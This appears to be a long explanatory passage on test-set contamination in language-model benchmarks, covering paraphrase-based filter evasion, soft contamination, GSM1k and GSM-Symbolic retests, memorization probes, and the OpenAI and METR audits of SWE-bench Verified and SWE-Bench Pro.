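Developers usually try to remove test questions with a word-overlap filter, which discards training text that shares a run of, say, 13 words with a test item. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that reworded questions easily get past such a filter. They had a language model paraphrase or translate test items, then trained versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the reworded items. The 13-billion-parameter version went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A coding version of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. These scores roughly matched or exceeded those of GPT-4, then a leading model.

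A filter that looked for shared runs of ten words caught none of the reworded questions. Yang and colleagues kept rewording each question until a filter no longer flagged it, so this result shows that evasion is easy but doesn't measure how often filters miss ordinary paraphrases. They also found paraphrases that nobody had planted. CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They propose retrieving the training items closest in meaning to each test item and having a strong language model judge whether they match.

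In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried standard filters on equivalents of benchmark items in a real training corpus. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the equivalents of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and 0.6% of the equivalents of MBPP tasks. The corpus's developers had already filtered it, which probably removed the easiest matches, but the standard filters clearly miss most of what remains.

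### Equivalent problems in an open corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They covered all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieved the texts closest to each test item. For the two coding benchmarks, a language model then classified each match as equivalent or not, where equivalent means that learning to solve the match would be enough to solve the test item. They call training on equivalent items soft contamination.

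They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP task and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program builds from logic trees, had none. For ZebraLogic, a set of program-generated logic grid puzzles, they found few equivalents but many exact copies, covering at least 49.5% of the test. The copies were in the data used in the reinforcement-learning stage, when Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. Although a program generated the puzzles, they could still be copied into training data because ZebraLogic's makers had published a fixed set.

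The figures for the coding benchmarks depend on a broad definition of equivalence. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line function that does this in another programming language. Another is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string, and its match is the textbook problem of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, 43% for MBPP and 63% for CodeForces had different problem statements and shared only the algorithm. Under this definition, any large collection of code will contain equivalents of beginner exercises, and a programming student would see them too.

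### What training on equivalents does

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly written equivalents of the questions in one half. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied reasoning for the answers. The researchers then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of equivalents.

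| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies (seen / unseen half) | Equivalents (seen / unseen half) | Related benchmark, before and after equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, then 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, then 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, then 67.0 |

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The gain on MuSR fits this description best, but the lack of transfer is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark. On ZebraLogic, training on equivalents barely helped and sometimes hurt, and comparing seen with unseen puzzles reveals little because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the "unseen" ones. Training on MBPP equivalents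 also raised accuracy on HumanEval, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

The MuSR result has a simpler explanation than soft contamination. Accuracy rose by about 20 points whether the model trained on exact copies of test items or on equivalents, and it rose just as much on the unseen half of the test as on the seen half. Information about particular test items therefore seems to have added almost nothing. The model probably learned how to solve this kind of mystery from a better model. Training on new MuSR puzzles that match no test item would have been a useful control. Spiesberger and colleagues instead trained on the most similar texts in the corpus, which made little difference, but the corpus contained nothing much like MuSR.

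They also tested a contamination rate meant to be realistic. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP task, about 40% were equivalents, so they estimated a natural rate of 4 in 10,000 training examples per test item. They applied this rate to each of 125 MuSR mysteries, which made equivalents 5% of the fine-tuning data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models fine-tuned on clean data. But the rate comes from beginner coding tasks, and the corpus contained no equivalents of MuSR mysteries. Olmo 3 also started at 49.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing between each mystery's two suspects, so much of the gain may again have come from learning how to do the task.

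If training on some benchmark questions also improves a model's answers to unseen ones, some experiments underestimate the effect of contamination. Bordt and colleagues compared the same model's performance on questions repeated in its training data and on held-back questions from the same benchmarks, so their method would not detect any benefit that both groups shared.

### From experiments to commercial models

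These experiments show that test questions in training data can raise scores, but the effect ranges from no gain to an almost perfect score. To estimate it for a commercial model, an outsider would need to know how many copies of the questions the model saw, at what stage of training, and how much new text it trained on afterward. Companies rarely publish this, and outsiders using statistical detectors can only try to infer exposure from the model's behavior.

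A developer could run a small version of the experiment on its own model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert some randomly chosen test items a known number of times. Comparing these with items they kept out shows how the model behaves on questions it has memorized. The developer can then estimate, for each remaining item i, the probability pᵢ that it leaked and the probability qᵢ that a clean model would answer it correctly. With yᵢ equal to 1 if the actual model answered correctly and 0 if not, one version of the corrected score is

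(1/n) Σ [ pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ ]

A correct answer to an item with an 80% chance of having leaked and a 40% chance of being solved without the leak would count as 0.52 instead of 1. In simulations with contaminated and clean versions of the same model, as few as 10 inserted examples were enough to calibrate simple estimates of pᵢ, the probability that an item leaked. These estimates were nearly perfect for items that appeared in the training data 64 times or more, but little better than chance for items that appeared once. Wei and colleagues simulated the leaks, so the method still needs to be tested on a model with unplanned contamination.

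These experiments cannot settle whether practicing on similar problems is illegitimate. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K practice problem that differed from a test problem only in its names and numbers, but left open whether to call that contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may reasonably want to train on every common task, since users benefit from a model that has practiced what they ask for. As with distributional contamination, whether such practice undermines a score depends on what the developer claims the score measures.

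## Retesting models on new or altered questions

People who can't inspect a model's training data can still test for memorization by giving the model new questions. If its original score reflects ability, the model should do about as well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, but it should do worse if it has memorized the old answers.

This inference needs the new questions to be equally hard, and it needs enough of them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's error rates on an old test S and a new test S′ into three parts:

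L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_D is the error rate the model would have on the whole population of questions behind the old test, and L_D′ is the same for the new test. A retest measures only the sum of the three parts. The first is how much better the model does on the old test than it would on the population behind it, for instance because developers tuned or trained on that test. The second comes from differences in difficulty or wording between the two populations, and the third from luck in drawing the new questions.

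### How large a drop has to be

The luck is the easiest part to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for comparing two models, and they also work for one model on two tests. If the model scores p₁ on n₁ questions and p₂ on n₂ separate questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For a model that scores about 80% on two tests of 1,200 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so a drop of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. With 164 questions in each test, the size of HumanEval, the standard error is 4.4 points and even an 8-point drop would not be significant. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals with Fewer than a Few Hundred Datapoints* argues that the resulting error bars are usually much too narrow.

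A retest can be more precise if each new question is an altered version of an old one. A model tends to get both versions right or both wrong, and this correlation, r, reduces the standard error of the difference between the two scores to √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂). With r = 0.5 and equally precise scores, the standard error is 29% smaller than it would be with no correlation. But fifty versions of one question provide much less information than fifty separate questions. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

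### The ImageNet retest

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labeling instructions. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

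The rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than older ones. Each additional point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7. If tuning to the test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

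Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder, and they had direct evidence that small choices in building a test set affect accuracy. ImageNet's creators paid workers to select the candidate images that showed a given object. Recht's team made three new test sets from the same pool of images, changing only how often workers had to have selected an image for it to be included. All the labels were correct, but average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original test on one set, 3.2 points below on another and 2.1 points above on the third.

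The main result comes from the first of these sets, which Recht and colleagues matched to the original by selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that even this matching was imperfect, because an image's selection frequency can only be estimated. Each estimate came from as few as ten workers, so an unclear image could seem as clear as an original one by chance. If the pool of new candidates contained more unclear images than ImageNet did, matching on these estimates would produce a harder test.

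A simple model shows how a harder test can lower every score without changing the order. Recht and colleagues suppose that classifier j has skill s_j and that image difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

Φ( (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If only the mean difficulty changes, every model moves by the same amount inside the brackets. A single shift of 0.34 takes original accuracies of 82.9%, 56.5% and 35.1% to 72.9%, 43.0% and 23.5%. The measured values were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, but a slight increase in difficulty would clearly be enough to explain the drop.

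### GSM1k: new questions matched to GSM8K

The best-known retest of language models controlled for difficulty more carefully. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the data-labeling company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 word problems modeled on GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from a language model.

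Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and was asked to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second group solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and Scale discarded any problem on which their answer differed from the writer's. Because language models make more mistakes with large numbers, Zhang and colleagues then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's as closely as possible.

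Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K, the set it was written to match. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. The timed comparison is too small to detect a modest difference in difficulty, but a general difference can't explain why some models scored lower on GSM1k and others didn't.

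The largest drop was about 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Because Zhang and colleagues tested many models, this pattern is more convincing than any single drop. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

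The leading models' scores may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic not to need memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues consider both explanations and lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. High scores also leave little room for a drop. If a model can solve 95% of such problems on its own, memorizing the rest adds at most 5 points, so a stable score is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

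To test whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the text of GSM8K's test questions. For a text of c characters, divided into tokens xᵢ, they computed

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A higher value means the model finds the text more predictable, which can be a sign that it was trained on that text. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This figure is given as the correlation itself in the fuller description in the text, but as the squared correlation in the abstract, which would mean a considerably stronger relationship.

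Several models don't fit the pattern. The test questions were most predictable for one version of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22b and least predictable for another, yet both versions' scores dropped by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although the questions were relatively unpredictable for it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model that scored its reasoning during training had passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. This fits the experiments in which a few diluted copies had no measurable effect. Scores may also drop because developers trained on similar problems or picked the version that did best on GSM8K. A drop on GSM1k is therefore good evidence that a GSM8K score is inflated, but it doesn't identify the cause.

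The best models soon scored close to the maximum on GSM1k. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, last updated in July 2025, the top seven models all scored between 94% and 97%, with error margins of about 1 point.

### Changing names, numbers and clauses

Altering existing problems takes less work than writing 1,205 new ones, and it keeps the reasoning steps the same. For *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), researchers mostly at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, specifying which values each variable could take, and adding conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 instances of each template, making 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on all of them.

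Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, but their main hypothesis was that language models of the time couldn't reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

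Part of their case came from GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini and from 95% to 63.1% for GPT-4o.

#### The statistical dispute

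In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) accept that the drops caused by irrelevant clauses are statistically significant for all 25 models. But they found only three models did significantly worse when the names and numbers changed, and one did significantly better. When they pooled results from seven models they considered roughly independent, the evidence for a general drop was weak (p = 0.047 or 0.078, depending on which seven they chose).

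The two sides disagree about how to treat the score on the original 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as an exact number and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. Nearly every drop was significant by this test. Ivanova and colleagues treat the original score as an estimate from a small sample, with a standard error of 4 points at 80% accuracy. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under those assumptions, but say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

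Neither test is ideal, because the first doesn't account for luck in the original 100 questions and the second treats the new questions as if they were unrelated to the old ones. A natural alternative is to treat the original questions as a 51st version of the test and check whether its score is unusual among the other 50. For Gemma2-9b, the scores on the new versions had a standard deviation of 3 points, so the original score was 2.6 standard deviations above their average. By this rough measure, scores dropped significantly for about nine of the 25 models.

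Some of the published scores also look like transcription errors. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and standard deviations on the altered questions, although the base model scored 50% on the originals and the tuned version scored 33%. The same is true of two versions of Llama3-8b. Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found depend on these entries.

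Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this problem by rerunning 20 of the models. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so it compares old and new questions from the same template. They found statistically significant changes in eight of the 20 models, not including Gemma-7b, before any correction for testing so many models.

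They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this in the paper's example, where the original question had 62 toys but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. They estimated that larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on this template by 4.5 points, and the model's overall drop was 5.9 points. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In Phi-2, it disappeared when the model could write code to do the arithmetic. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

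Users would care about arithmetic mistakes, but when a model sets up a problem correctly and then adds wrongly, the mistake is not evidence that the model memorized the original question or that it can't reason.

#### Newer models

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its version of the test, so a language model wrote new clauses for 945 questions. With all of these clauses included, the large drop appeared again.

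A second language model checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. Many of the others could reasonably have changed the answer, such as a remark that a reviewer had later reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. On the 117 approved questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few questions, a true drop of a few points could go unnoticed, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points could not. The two models used as checkers often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant, but the drop disappeared whichever one was used.

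Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all the original failures. One of the Apple questions gives today's prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what someone should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview applied the 10% reduction, which is clearly wrong. Still, the 2026 results give no reason to think strong current models have a general weakness of this kind on grade-school problems.

### Completing questions from their openings

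Retests are more informative when combined with direct evidence of memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used both to investigate a strange result about Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved these models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

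Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

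Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench, which has newer problems. Nobody can reliably guess the missing numbers in a mathematics problem, so this is strong evidence that the model had trained on MATH-500 questions. The low LiveMathBench score strengthens that evidence, because a model that was merely good at predicting how such questions end should have done well on both.

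To find out what the random rewards were doing, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator that produces arithmetic expressions with a chosen number of steps. They generated the problems after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have seen them. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. It improved steadily when rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

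Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling memorized answers, and they explain how random rewards could have this effect. The training method limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, usually to 20% of its current value in either direction. A token that already has a probability of 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, so random rewards push it up more than down. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce outputs that already had a high probability, including memorized answers.

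But this mechanism would also strengthen a correct answer that the model had worked out for itself. Much of the apparent gain came from the answer format, since the untrained model did far better on MATH-500 without the standard chat formatting, and training mostly brought it up to that level. The two tests also differ in content and scoring. The arithmetic test uses long decimal calculations instead of competition problems, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses only on that test. Repeating the random-reward training on new competition problems would have been a closer comparison. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorized much of MATH-500 is very strong, but the evidence that memorization explains the random-reward gains is only suggestive. Neither result shows that Alibaba put the questions in the training data on purpose, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a broad web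 crawl picked them up.

### Tests that renew their questions

New test questions are useful only until they leak, so some benchmarks add more on a schedule. *LiveBench* (2024) takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and grades the answers automatically. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does the same for programming. Because each question has a date, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after the end of its training data. A sudden drop in scores after that date suggests contamination.

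A model can't have memorized the exact questions in a test if they first appeared after it finished training. Developers can still practice on similar problems, however, and the protection is temporary. According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. If questions become public as soon as they enter the test, a model whose training data ends two months before an evaluation could have seen about two-thirds of the questions in that evaluation.

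Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. When LiveBench appeared, the best models scored below 70%, but its makers write harder questions as models improve, so a later score of 70% means something different. To compare an old model with a new one, someone has to run both on the same questions, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn the old model. Comparing a model's scores on different monthly batches is also imprecise. Each batch is a sixth of LiveBench's roughly 1,000 questions, or about 167, so for a model that scores 80%, the difference between two batches has a standard error of 4.4 points.

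Running several models on both batches helps because harder new questions should lower every model's score. A drop is informative when one model loses much more than others of similar ability. The table uses the same reasoning to list explanations for drops in general, and more than one can be true at once.

| What a drop can mean | Pattern to expect | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization of the old questions | Some models drop much more than others of similar ability | Ask the model to complete old questions from their openings, and compare with questions published after its training |
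| Tuning to the old test | The models that developers tuned most on the test lose the most | Plot new scores against old ones for many models and look for smaller gains at the top |
| Brittleness | The model fails after harmless changes of wording or detail | Make the same changes to questions that were never public; a brittle model will drop there too |
| Harder or ambiguous questions | Nearly all models drop, and their order stays about the same | Test people and models whose training data is older than the benchmark, compare the sizes of the numbers, and check for second readings |
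| Noise | The drop is within about two standard errors and doesn't recur | Use more questions, or pair each new question with an old one |

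## Audits of coding benchmarks: leaked solutions and faulty tests

People who run a retest usually assume the old questions and their grading were sound. Auditors check that assumption by reading the questions, the graders and the models' failed answers. The best-documented audits are of SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. OpenAI launched one version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

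### From bug report to graded task

The tasks in the original SWE-bench (2023) come from changes that programmers had already made to 12 open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub. Such a change usually starts with an issue, in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. If the project's maintainers approve it, they merge it into the project.

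To turn a repair into a task, the benchmark makers restore the code to its state before the fix and give it to the AI system with the text of the issue. The system writes its own fix, called a patch, without seeing the official one or the tests. The patch must pass two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the official fix. The second passes both before and after the official fix, so it catches patches that break something else.

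This produces realistic tasks that a computer can grade, but Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that developers wrote most of the tests to confirm one particular fix, not to accept every fix that works.

By 2024, OpenAI knew that some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In some cases, for example, an unreliable software environment made valid solutions fail. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, call it one of the best public tests of coding agents. They note that it consists mainly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects, and rate its contamination risk as high.

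### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

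The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict and required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had various other faults.

One of the overly strict tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagrams of a program to show the data types that programmers have declared. The official fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file starts by importing that function by name. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, its patch fails even if its diagrams are correct, because the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run.

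The other common fault is testing for fixes that the task doesn't describe. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where one would expect to find unfair tests. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record at the time. But OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and models did solve some of them. OpenAI also does not report a similar review of tasks that o3 solved easily. Such a review would have shown how often the engineers object to a fair test.

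Aggarwal and Hu later audited all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. Among tasks that earlier evidence had marked as fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. Across the whole benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

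Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They used a language model to loosen test requirements that the descriptions had left open, and regraded 2,186 patches from leading agents. These patches had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% of them passed the looser tests.

Loosening a fair test also lets more patches pass, so as a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the failed patches on those tasks, 29% then passed. Most came from five tasks, and the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected there were mostly incomplete fixes. The gap between this 29% and the 61% for flagged tasks is good evidence that the flagged tests reject correct work. But some of the 61% are probably incomplete fixes too, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were correct.

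### Do models remember the official fixes?

OpenAI also gave up the benchmark because of contamination. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

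To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

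There is one published example for each model, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task about usernames. It described the bug and reproduced the corrected pattern from the official fix. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the fix.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the official fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. The hint gives away most of the answer, so only the password check suggests memory.
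- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But these are old lines that the official fix deleted. An agent working on the task can read them in the code it receives, so remembering them would give it no advantage.

OpenAI concluded that all the models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. That is plausible, but the training data needn't have included the benchmark itself, because the fixes are in the projects' public code and new features are in their release notes. Even if a developer removed every copy of SWE-bench from its training data, the model would still learn the fixes and features from these sources. This is close to what Angulo and colleagues call derivative contamination.

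The probes also don't show how much memorization raised the scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. A model that reproduces a fix after persistent questioning may not recall it during an ordinary test, when it has only the issue and the code. The `edit_only` case is better evidence of recall during a test, because GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter while solving the task.

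### Patches that pass but fall short

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can also accept patches that aren't good enough. In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave their main reason.

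The maintainers also reviewed 47 official human fixes that the projects had merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even with this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic tests.

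Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for poor style, which doesn't mean that the tests were wrong. METR also stresses that the models had only one attempt, while human developers can revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

Aggarwal and Hu cite more direct evidence of false acceptance from the SWE-ABS project, whose researchers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading submissions.

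One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one. But with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI had chosen tasks that were hard for its model. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge a patch, which is a higher standard than whether it works.

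### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the official fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale kept tasks with vague issues and had experts write a clearer problem statement and a list of requirements for each one.

Only 731 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are public. They come from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. But the code is still on the internet, and OpenAI's probes in February also found some recall of these tasks, though less often and never of a complete fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it added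 a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

Another 276 tasks use private code from startups. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale considers the private scores a more realistic measure of how well models handle unfamiliar code. However, the private tasks may be harder, and the drop for Claude is small enough to be due to chance.

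Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, made the first published challenge to Pro's grading. It picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

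Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and the figures depend on the accuracy of its judge. Each benchmark had 900 runs, but runs on the same task tend to share the same grading fault, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 900. If the task alone determined whether a run was graded wrongly, the 24% figure could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

#### OpenAI's second audit

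OpenAI's audit of Pro had similar results. OpenAI published it in July 2026, the same week it released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack noted in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

OpenAI first used an automatic filter on the tasks, the models' attempts and the tests to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. It then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents examined each task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

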